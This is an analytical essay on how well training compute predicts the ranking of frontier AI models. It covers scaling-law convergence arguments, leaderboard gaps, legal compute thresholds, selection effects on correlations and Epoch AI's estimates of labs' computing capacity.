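Compute could also become less decisive if each increase buys a smaller improvement. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that diminishing returns will eventually bring cheap models close to the best ones. They started from a published scaling law:

$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

They imagined a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on every model, and a rich one who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit from chips that do 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year and from algorithms that make it 2.8 times as productive. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the rich one's 14-fold. If $C_0$ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, the gap in loss after $t$ years is

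$$\Delta L = 1070\left[(3.9^t C_0)^{-0.155} - (14^t C_0)^{-0.155}\right]$$

The gap widens at first but must eventually close, because both terms shrink towards zero. With $C_0$ at $10^{20}$ FLOP, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it falls to 0.09, although the rich developer now spends $336 million on a model and the meek one still spends $1,000. With the shallower exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, the gap peaks only after nine or ten years.

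The same curve applies to competition between rich labs, although the scenario is about cheap models. Doubling the compute of a $10^{24}$ FLOP run lowers the loss by 0.021, while doubling that of a $10^{26}$ FLOP run lowers it by only 0.010. If one leading lab always used twice as much compute as another, their losses would therefore become more similar as both scaled up.

Gundlach and colleagues had little direct evidence that this was happening. Commercial models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had rapidly closed in on the best MMLU-Pro scores, but that shows convergence between models with different running costs, not different training costs. They had no training-compute figures for these models, and when they used parameter counts instead, the gap looked constant or even growing. They also acknowledged that their argument might fail for reinforcement learning, which teaches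 models skills beyond predicting human text, and in competitive settings, where a small advantage can decide who wins.

### Why the choice of scale matters

The most developed reply is *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes all three researchers from the earlier paper. It shows that convergence depends on how capability is measured. On any scale with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right, the meek developer eventually catches up. On a scale without a maximum, the gap closes only if scores grow more slowly than $\log\log C$, which is extremely slow.

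The ECI does not meet that condition because, as Epoch AI points out, it has no maximum score, and it rises roughly in line with log compute. At about 9 points for every tenfold increase in compute, a developer whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year would extend its lead over the meek one by about 5 points a year for as long as the trend held. If one leading lab kept using twice as much compute as another, the gap between them would stay at about 2.8 points.

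A benchmark can have a maximum score even when the skill it measures has no limit. Fogelson and colleagues describe one software engineer who wants a coding agent that is reliable on tasks of a few hours, and another who wants one that can handle the longest tasks possible. As success rates on the short tasks approach 100%, the first engineer sees less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The second keeps seeing a difference, because the length of task a model can manage has no upper limit. Chess shows both patterns. Engines keep improving with more compute, but any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion.

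Even if all scores approach the same maximum, the model with more compute may always rank slightly ahead, and its developer would then win every prize that goes only to first place. Fogelson and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover such contests, and that the chance of winning is the better measure where luck affects the result.

Chance affects the order of models more as a test becomes easier for them. Using Mertens and colleagues' slope for all models, doubling compute raises a score of 50% to about 56%, and a score of 95% to about 96%. On a 500-question test, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about 3.2 points near 50% and 1.3 points near 95%. The gain from doubling compute is therefore nearly twice the standard error near 50%, but smaller than the standard error near 95%. Score differences due to efficiency shrink too, so compute still accounts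 for about the same share of the real differences, but chance decides the order more often than it would on a harder test.

### Are the leaders getting closer?

Arena ratings suggest that the top models are getting closer together. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) compared ratings in eight categories, such as coding and creative writing, between July 2024 and September 2026. The gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4-fold, so the gaps did not shrink just because the same companies had released more models.

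The ECI shows no such crowding over a similar period. In Epoch AI's September data, the leader was 4.0 points ahead of the tenth-best model at the end of July 2024, 5.6 points ahead on 1 September 2025 and 5.4 points ahead a year later. The older scores are uncertain, so this is weak evidence that the gap has grown, but there is no sign that it halved. Arena's scale has no maximum either, so Fogelson and colleagues' distinction doesn't explain the disagreement by itself. Arena scores may have moved closer together because many prompts are now easy enough for all the top models to answer well, which leaves voters little reason to prefer one.

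Raman and colleagues also offer an explanation that involves more than compute. In their model, developers who fall behind in a skill still have easy improvements left to make, while the leader has used up most of them. Consistent with this, a developer that trailed the best competitor by an extra 10 points in a category gained about 4.8 points more in that category with its next release. The study doesn't include training compute, so it can't show whether developers caught up through larger runs, better methods or training aimed at their weaknesses.

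Even as developers have caught up with one another, their models have kept different strengths. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer's models were either stronger in every quarter than their overall rating implied or weaker in every quarter. Anthropic's, for example, were always weaker in the English category, and those of Cohere, a Canadian developer, were always stronger in creative writing.

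Gaps further from the top have not closed either. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points since January 2026. At Ho and colleagues' average slope, that gap is equivalent to about seven times the compute. The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the lag averaged four months, slightly longer than in October 2025. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, and never less than four. Groups of developers can therefore stay in the same order for years, even while the companies at the top change places every few months.

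## Definitions of "frontier" and how each changes the result

How closely training compute tracks the order of frontier models also depends on which models count as "frontier". Researchers and lawmakers define the term in at least four ways: by rank in training compute, by a fixed amount of compute, by a record score, or by distance from the best score. The same data can show a strong positive correlation under one definition and a negative one under another.

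### Definitions based on compute

Epoch AI's database has a "Frontier model" field, which marks 138 of its 3,731 models. Epoch AI's guide to the fields defines these as models that were among the top five by training compute at release, but the overview of the same database online in June 2026 gives the top ten. Anyone who relies on the field should check which rule produced it. Under either rule, the compute needed to qualify rises as developers train larger models.

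A ranking by compute has to leave out models that have no compute figure. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models had no figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all three set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Laws use fixed thresholds instead:

| Law | Training compute | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than $10^{25}$ FLOP | Enforceable since August 2026 |
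| California, SB 53 | More than $10^{26}$ operations | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than $10^{26}$ operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than $10^{26}$ operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The EU threshold creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", while the three state laws use their thresholds to define a "frontier model". Illinois passed the most recent of these state laws in July 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), describes the three laws as an emerging national standard.

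California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run toward a model's compute total, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's law has the same rule, according to the statute text in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026). Under both laws, a reasoning model's total therefore includes the compute used to train its base model. An early version of New York's law also covered distilled models, but legislators dropped them from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

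The federal government has moved away from defining frontier models by compute. An executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and use it to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). This defines the frontier by score, but outsiders can't reproduce the resulting list because the benchmark is classified.

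### Definitions based on scores

For its analysis of trends in the ECI, Epoch AI defined the frontier as the models that had the highest score when they were released. It applied this rule separately to 13 reasoning models and 10 non-reasoning models. Five of the 10, including GPT-4.5, had the highest score only among non-reasoning models, because o1-mini or o1 had already scored higher.

That leaves 18 overall records between March 2023 and June 2026. OpenAI set 13 of them, Anthropic three and Google two. A study of record-holders would therefore include no models from xAI, Meta or any Chinese developer, and most of its models would come from OpenAI, which rarely discloses compute.

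When the frontier is defined as models that set a record, small score differences decide which models are included. OpenAI's o3-pro is included because it scored 0.45 points more than o3. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.9 points less than Claude Fable 5 and is therefore excluded, although the 90% interval around its score is almost six points wide.

A definition by distance avoids this problem by including everything close to the leader. The number of models then depends on how close they have to be. In the data from 1 September 2026, the counts were:

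| Maximum distance from the best ECI score | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 | 2 |
| 5 points | 8 | 2 |
| 7 points | 17 | 6 |
| 10 points | 31 | 8 |

Moving the limit from five points to seven triples the number of developers counted as frontier. The intervals around individual scores are often wider than this two-point change.

Distance can also be measured in months. One definition includes every model that at least matches the record from six months earlier. The record on 1 March 2026 was 156.22, and 13 models from five developers had reached it by September. xAI's Grok 4.6 missed it by 0.07 points. Another definition uses the average trend of 14 points a year to convert six months into seven points, which gives 17 models and includes xAI.

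### The largest models and the best models

The choice between these definitions matters because the models with the most compute do not always have the best scores. In September 2025, Epoch AI pointed out that the two groups had diverged. Most of the leading models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs had grown about fivefold a year.

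The growth rate fits Epoch AI's compute estimates for GPT-4 and Grok-3, which differ by a factor of 22. Grok-3 came out 23 months after GPT-4, and fivefold yearly growth over that time also gives a factor of 22.

The compute of the leading models is less certain. Epoch AI's examples of these were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. It estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 1.6 times GPT-4's compute, with a range of 0.5 to almost 5 times, and its list has no figure for o3. It named Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as a large model that didn't clearly beat its rivals, and said Behemoth had exceeded three times GPT-4's compute. But its preliminary estimate for the model, $5.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, is only 2.5 times GPT-4's.

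Grok-3, the better example, had the largest known training run when it came out, but it scored 139.1 on the ECI, 3.6 points below o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Reinforcement learning for reasoning explains much of the gap, as it does for GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5.

California's definition of a "frontier model" sets a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP of training compute. McCandlish said that some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than that. If so, they are not "frontier models" under the definition. Grok-3 is well above the threshold, although by September 2026 it was 23 points behind the best model on the ECI.

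The two frontiers may have moved closer together since then, at least at OpenAI. Its largest training run yet produced GPT-6 Astra, which was tied for first on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026.

### Ten models under four definitions

An invented set of ten models, listed in order of release, shows how much the definition can change a correlation.

| Model | Log compute (FLOP) | Score | Top three by compute at release | Above $10^{26}$ FLOP | Record at release | Within 10 points of the best |
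|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avon | 25.8 | 42 | Yes | | Yes | |
| Clyde | 25.5 | 40 | Yes | | | |
| Dart | 25.4 | 46 | Yes | | Yes | |
| Exe | 23.9 | 26 | | | | |
| Forth | 26.2 | 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humber | 24.6 | 35 | | | | |
| Mersey | 26.6 | 47 | Yes | Yes | | |
| Severn | 25.7 | 55 | | | Yes | Yes |
| Tamar | 26.9 | 54 | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Trent | 26.1 | 59 | | Yes | Yes | Yes |

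The next table gives the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between log compute and score for each group. Squaring it gives R².

| Definition | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 10 | 0.82 |
| Top three by compute at release | 6 | 0.79 |
| Record at release | 5 | 0.43 |
| Within 10 points of the best | 4 | −0.19 |
| Above $10^{26}$ FLOP | 4 | −0.31 |
| Above $10^{25}$ FLOP | 8 | 0.42 |

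An analyst could use these ten models to argue that compute matters a great deal or not at all. Replacing the American threshold with the European one is enough to change the correlation from −0.31 to 0.42.

The negative values are weak evidence because, with four models, a correlation must be above 0.95 or below -0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Real studies of the leading models often have samples nearly as small.

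Defining the frontier by compute rank at release keeps the correlation high here partly because the sample includes models from different periods. Avon and Clyde qualified when training runs were smaller, and they stay in the sample alongside Tamar, so the group spans a factor of about 30 in compute. The four models above $10^{26}$ FLOP span a factor of only six. The first three models released qualify by rank automatically, because nothing came before them.

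Mersey and Tamar, the two largest runs, are not among the record-holders because neither beat the best earlier model. Severn, which used an eighth of Mersey's compute, did set a record and is included. The record-holders alone are therefore not enough to tell how often a very large run fails to take the lead.

### What selection does to R² and the slope

In a large sample, the effect of selection can be calculated. Suppose that compute explains 70% of the variance in scores across all models, that both quantities are normally distributed, and that an analyst keeps only the tenth of models with the most compute. The variance of log compute in this group is 17% of what it was, while efficiency varies as much as before. If $k$ is the share of variance that remains, then

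$$R^2_{\text{selected}} = \frac{k\,R^2}{1 - R^2 + k\,R^2}$$

With $k$ = 0.17 and an overall $R^2$ of 0.70, the $R^2$ among the top tenth of models by compute is 0.28. Selecting the top tenth by score instead gives the same value, because correlation is symmetric in its two variables.

R² falls equally whether models are chosen by compute or by score. Choosing them by compute leaves the slope unchanged, but choosing them by score cuts it to 40% of its true value, so a real gain of 9 ECI points would look like a gain of less than 4.

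When "frontier" means the top tenth of models by score, the slope of score against compute falls because a model with a small training run gets in only if its developer used compute unusually well, while a model with a large run can get in with ordinary methods. The smaller runs in this group therefore tend to be more efficient, even if size and efficiency are unrelated across all models, and the slope understates the benefit of compute. If a study selects models by score and then reports diminishing returns to compute, that result may come from how it selected the models.

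Measurement errors in compute, which also lower R², come on top of this.

Some lists mix the two kinds of selection. According to Epoch AI, a model can enter its "notable" subset by advancing the state of the art or by costing more than a million dollars to develop, among other criteria. The models most likely to be missing are therefore cheap ones with ordinary scores, which make the overall relationship look strong when they are included. In the invented set, these are Exe and Humber, and leaving them out cuts the correlation from 0.82 to 0.42.

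### How fixed thresholds change over time

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows every year. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 10 notable models would have passed $10^{26}$ FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. Its slower and faster scenarios put the 2030 count at 61 and 528. For $10^{27}$ FLOP, the projected count starts growing a year later but still exceeds 100 by 2030.

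The projection counts each large training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, count as one model. The ECI lists them separately, with scores 6.6 points apart.

We can't easily tell whether the projection is on track, because nobody has a reliable count of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Crowell & Moring wrote in July 2026 that only a handful exceeded that threshold. The think tank Brookings wrote in an article on California's law that none did. Brookings is probably wrong, since Epoch AI rates its estimate for Grok-3 as high-precision, and even a third of that estimate would be $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The only other model above the threshold on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list was Claude Opus 4, with a speculative estimate of $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. GPT-4.5 may also exceed the threshold, but estimates for it fall on both sides.

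The European threshold is further behind the largest models. Besides the 33 models on its mid-2025 list, Epoch AI couldn't rule out another 22. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51 of the Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved. California's Department of Technology must review that state's definitions every year and may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review.

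A fixed threshold also has a drawback for a study of rankings, because R² would rise over time simply as the sample's range of compute widened. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, or almost a hundredfold in three years. A sample of all models above $10^{26}$ FLOP would then cover two more orders of magnitude at the end of those three years than at the start.

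A threshold that moves with the largest run avoids this. Epoch AI also counted models trained with more than 10% of the compute of the largest run. Past years typically had three such models, and its median projection for 2030 is 11. This sample always covers one order of magnitude of compute, so its R² can be compared across years, though it will usually be low.

### Models that outsiders never see

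Epoch AI's database can include only publicly known models, and developers decide which of theirs the public hears about. Epoch AI thinks the largest models of any period are likely to be among the known ones. But a model can be in the compute data or the ECI data without being in both. Llama 4 Behemoth had a compute estimate while Meta was still training it, but it has no entry in the ECI data of September 2026.

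Regulators may eventually have longer lists of frontier developers than researchers do. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU AI Act may cover a model even if its developer never releases it. New York's law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold, whether or not the model is on sale. Large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). But registration identifies companies, and a study of compute and rankings needs figures for individual models.

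Leaving out unreleased models can bias the correlation in either direction, depending on why their developers held them back. If a lab shelves a large model because it performed poorly, outsiders see only the large runs that worked, and compute looks like a more reliable predictor of capability than it is. If a lab keeps a large, strong model for its own use and releases a smaller one, the public data omit a data point that would have supported the link between compute and capability.

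## Comparing labs by total computing capacity and best model

Few people outside the leading labs know how much compute their best models took to train, but a lab's total computing capacity is easier to estimate. Chip makers report their sales, companies announce how much power their data centres draw, and financial reports include cloud bills. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) used such evidence to estimate the capacity of five large developers at the end of 2025. Ranking labs by capacity makes it possible to compare them without the missing FLOP figures for individual models, but it leaves only five labs to compare. A lab with popular models can also afford more chips, so a match between capacity and model quality need not mean that compute produced the better models.

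### How Epoch AI estimates capacity

The estimates are in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, and a newer GB200 counts as about 2.5. The totals include all the computing a lab uses for research, training and serving users, whether it owns the chips or rents them.

| Lab | Median, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Power capacity it disclosed |
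| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its two known data centres |

SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX has bought.

OpenAI said it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, and a GB200 draws about 2,090. At those rates, a megawatt can power about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to match the computing power of about 1,210 H100s. Epoch AI inferred OpenAI's mix of chips from Nvidia's sales and estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s. A separate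 calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave a similar figure, 1.64 million.

The Anthropic estimate is less certain because it starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. About half of that probably powered Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than the newest Nvidia chips. Epoch AI used 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which gives 1.19 million. Spending suggests a lower number. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, and 42% of OpenAI's capacity would be 0.73 million, below the bottom of the interval. That is probably too low, since Anthropic seems to have had 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents at two Amazon sites alone. To explain the gap, Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

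For Google DeepMind, the problem is to separate the lab from its parent company. Epoch AI estimated that Google owned chips worth 4.98 million H100-equivalents, that 69% of this capacity was up and running, and that DeepMind used 46% of the running chips:

$$4.98 \times 0.69 \times 0.46 \approx 1.58 \text{ million}$$

The 46% is largely guesswork, and Epoch AI considers anything from about a third to two-thirds plausible. The estimate for Meta has the same weakness, because Meta also uses its chips to recommend posts and advertisements. The estimate for SpaceXAI is the firmest, because nearly all of the company's capacity was in two data centres near Memphis that it has described in some detail. Epoch AI's documentation now lists 635,000 for SpaceXAI instead of 615,000, which leaves the company in fifth place.

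If the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, there is a 62% chance that OpenAI really had more capacity than Google DeepMind, and a 68% chance that Anthropic had more than Meta. The chance that OpenAI had more than Anthropic is higher, at 92%.

Total capacity is also only loosely related to the size of a training run. A 90-day run of $10^{27}$ FLOP needs about 325,000 H100s at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. That is 19% of OpenAI's capacity and 53% of SpaceXAI's, so even the smallest of the five labs could have done such a run by putting off much of its other work. A lab with more capacity can run more experiments and serve more users while it trains.

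The labs also divide their capacity differently. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving users that year, or about 60% on research and training. If each dollar bought the same capacity, excluding serving would reduce OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic from 46% to about 21%. Epoch AI thinks it quite plausible that DeepMind had more research capacity than OpenAI.

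### Capacity and the best model

The next table lists each lab's capacity rank and its best model's ECI score. The scores come from data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026.

| Lab | Capacity rank | Best model by end of 2025 | Best model by end of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 154.6 |
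| Anthropic | 3 | Claude Opus 4.5, 150.0 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 |
| Meta | 4 | Llama 4 Maverick, 133.0 | Muse Spark 1.1, 154.3 |
| SpaceXAI | 5 | Grok 4, 146.9 | Grok 4.5, 153.9 |

At the end of 2025, labs ranked in the same order by total computing capacity and by best model, except that SpaceXAI had a better model than Meta but less capacity. The rank correlation was 0.9. By July 2026, Anthropic had moved from third to first in capability, and the rank correlation between the July capability order and the December capacities was 0.7.

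Five labs can be ranked in 120 ways. If capacity were unrelated to capability, every ranking would be equally likely, and the chance of matching the capacity order at least as well as the 2025 scores do would be 4% (5 of the 120 rankings). For the July scores, the chance would be 12% (14 of 120).

The 4% is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but it covers only positive correlations. An analyst who would have been equally interested in a strong negative correlation has to double it to 8%. With five labs, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal meets the 5% threshold on this two-sided test. The July result is not an independent confirmation, because it reuses the same labs and capacity figures.

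Small changes to the capacity ranking affect the rank correlation a lot. Epoch AI's intervals imply a nearly 40% chance that Google DeepMind had more capacity than OpenAI. If it did, the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.8 for the 2025 scores and from 0.7 to 0.6 for July. If instead Anthropic's capacity was in line with its spending, Anthropic drops behind Meta, and the correlation falls to 0.7 for the 2025 scores and 0.4 for July.

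Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps between labs. At the end of 2025, the labs' order by capacity nearly matched their order by ECI, but R² between log capacity and ECI was only 0.27 because Meta's best model scored 14 points below the next-lowest lab's. Without Meta, R² for the other four labs is 0.92. Because one lab makes that much difference, neither value supports a strong conclusion.

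The narrow range of capacity is part of the reason. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much capacity as SpaceXAI. Within a model family, scores rise by about 9 ECI points for every tenfold increase in training compute. If labs' best scores rose as steeply with total capacity, that difference would account for 4 points, but the best scores at the end of 2025 spanned 22 points.

### How the result changes with the date

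Labs release new models every few weeks, so the rank correlation depends on the date of the comparison. All the values below use the December 2025 capacities.

| Best scores up to | Order of labs by ECI | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, SpaceXAI, Meta | 0.9 |
| 31 March 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI, Meta | 0.8 |
| 30 April 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI | 0.9 |
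| 31 July 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI | 0.7 |
| 13 August 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI, Meta | 0.6 |

The correlation stays positive throughout, mostly because OpenAI ranks in the top two and Meta and SpaceXAI rank low. Much of the rest depends on score differences of a point or less. At the end of July, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI were within 0.7 points of one another, and the 90% interval around each score was about four points wide. Reversing the order of those three would cut the correlation from 0.7 to 0.1. Swapping Anthropic and OpenAI, which were 0.8 points apart, would raise it to 0.9.

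Later scores are less complete. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. By 23 October, Epoch AI scored both Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 at 166, behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which tied for first. Fable 5.1's rise from 164 does not necessarily mean the model improved, because Epoch AI refits all the scores together as new results arrive. If Meta and SpaceXAI were still behind Google in October, the rank correlation was between 0.7 and 0.8, depending on which of the two ranked higher. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic still had the top two models.

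The correlation depends on the subject tested as much as on the date. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software version, three points behind Fable 5.1. With the other labs' places unchanged, ranking by software instead of mathematics lowers the correlation with capacity by 0.2. The mismatch between capacity and rank was greater on a test of long office projects. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rating of 1609 on that test in October, according to Artificial Analysis, behind Grok 4.7 (1638), Meta's Muse Wonder (1659) and the Chinese lab Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (1678).

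The capacities have also changed since December. Anthropic rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in May 2026, which added about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and gained roughly another 200,000 at Amazon's campus in Indiana. Those two additions alone would bring Anthropic to about 1.67 million, almost OpenAI's December figure. SpaceXAI still had around 1.1 million in mid-2026. Epoch AI has not yet published 2026 medians for all five labs, so nobody can repeat the comparison with current capacities.

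### Do good models bring more compute?

Total computing capacity and model quality could be positively correlated even if extra compute did nothing to improve models. A lab with a strong model attracts paying users and can buy more chips with the revenue. It also needs chips to serve those users, and these count towards its capacity. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that rapid growth had greatly increased the company's need for computing power, according to a New York Times article quoted in Parekh's *AI*.

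Anthropic's finances fit this account. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that its revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion a year during 2025 and had reportedly reached a yearly rate of $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August. In November, Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending was growing about threefold a year, slower than Anthropic's. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

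If both trends had held from 2025, Anthropic's spending would have caught up with OpenAI's in about 2028. Anthropic seems to be catching up sooner. Its third-quarter spending comes to almost $40 billion a year, about four-fifths of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend in 2026. This comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's relative spending, because a rate from late in the year will be higher than a full-year average when spending is growing this fast.

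Spending is also an unreliable guide to capacity. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) says that $5 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter total was for short-term capacity, which cost far more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. For example, Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100-equivalents, or $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, whereas Epoch AI estimates that Meta's long-term cloud contracts from 2025 cost $1.20 to $1.50.

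However, investment in computing capacity sometimes comes before revenue. In November 2025, when Anthropic was earning less than $9 billion a year, it announced a $50 billion investment in computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. The lenders were relying on future income, and most wanted protection. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guaranteed much of the debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed portion but wanted 8.5% on the portion without a guarantee, which would also be repaid last.

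Anthropic has continued to make spending commitments well beyond its income. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company returned to an operating loss on revenue of $17 billion. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) put its purchase and lease commitments at 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Labs can therefore buy compute because of expected success as well as past success, so capacity is still partly a result of how good people think a lab's models are.

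Timing offers a rough test of which way the cause runs. Epoch AI has estimates for the end of 2024, too:

| Lab | Capacity, end of 2024 | Growth in 2025 | Best ECI, end of 2024 | ECI gain in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 3.8× | 135.2 | 17.9 |
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 4.5× | 142.7 | 12.4 |
| Meta | 248,000 | 4.0× | 129.0 | 4.1 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 5.7× | 134.3 | 15.7 |
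| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 3.0× | 130.8 | 16.1 |

Labs' computing capacity at the end of 2024 has a rank correlation of 0.6 with their best models' scores a year later, while scores at the end of 2024 have a rank correlation of 0.9 with capacity a year later. Scores therefore predicted later capacity better than capacity predicted later scores, as one would expect if success lets labs buy more compute.

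The evidence is thin, though. The labs' order by ECI was the same at both dates, so the whole difference comes from Anthropic overtaking Meta and OpenAI overtaking Google DeepMind in computing capacity. Within each pair, the labs' 2024 intervals overlap heavily. Epoch AI's alternative 2024 estimate for OpenAI, based on the company's cloud spending, is 506,000, which would already have put OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind.

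The labs that added the most capacity in 2025 did not improve the most either. The rank correlation between growth in capacity and gain in ECI is −0.5. With five labs, this could easily be chance, and labs that start further behind have more room to catch up. But it does not support the idea that buying chips faster raises a lab's scores by the end of the same year.

Google and Meta are useful cases because their advertising businesses could pay for most of their compute without relying on sales of AI models. Google DeepMind ranked second in both capacity and capability at the end of 2025, which is consistent with the view that compute makes models better. Meta had five-sixths of Anthropic's capacity, but its best model scored 17 points lower than Anthropic's. Evidently, a company can use money from other businesses to build capacity without getting a comparably capable model, at least for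 a while.

In mid-2026, SpaceX owned more computing capacity than its own lab, SpaceXAI, was using, and rented part of it to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic had the best model on the ECI in July, while SpaceXAI's best model was the weakest of the five labs' top models. When labs can rent chips from one another, capacity tends to go to those with the most demand, which raises the correlation between capacity and model quality without any further training.

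### Talent, data and release dates

Meta's recovery in 2026 is hard to credit to compute alone. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 19.5 points more than Llama 4 Maverick had a year earlier. During 2025, Meta hired many well-known researchers and spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of Scale AI, a data company. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also promised the lab more compute per researcher than any rival. Because Meta added researchers and chips at about the same time, the scores can't show which mattered more.

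The number of staff is no better a guide to a lab's rank than the number of chips. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of employees but far fewer than Google DeepMind, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*. What the staff work on may matter more. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* argues that OpenAI lacked focus during its years in the lead, with plans for video, wearable devices, shopping agents and a social network, and that nearly all insiders thought Anthropic had pulled ahead by early 2026. On the general ECI, however, OpenAI was 5 points ahead at the end of 2025 and kept the lead until June. The insiders may have been thinking mainly of coding.

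Better training data could also explain part of the differences between labs. Patel and Han found that it had helped pretraining more than newer model designs had. The leading labs don't publish their data, so outsiders can't measure how much it matters.

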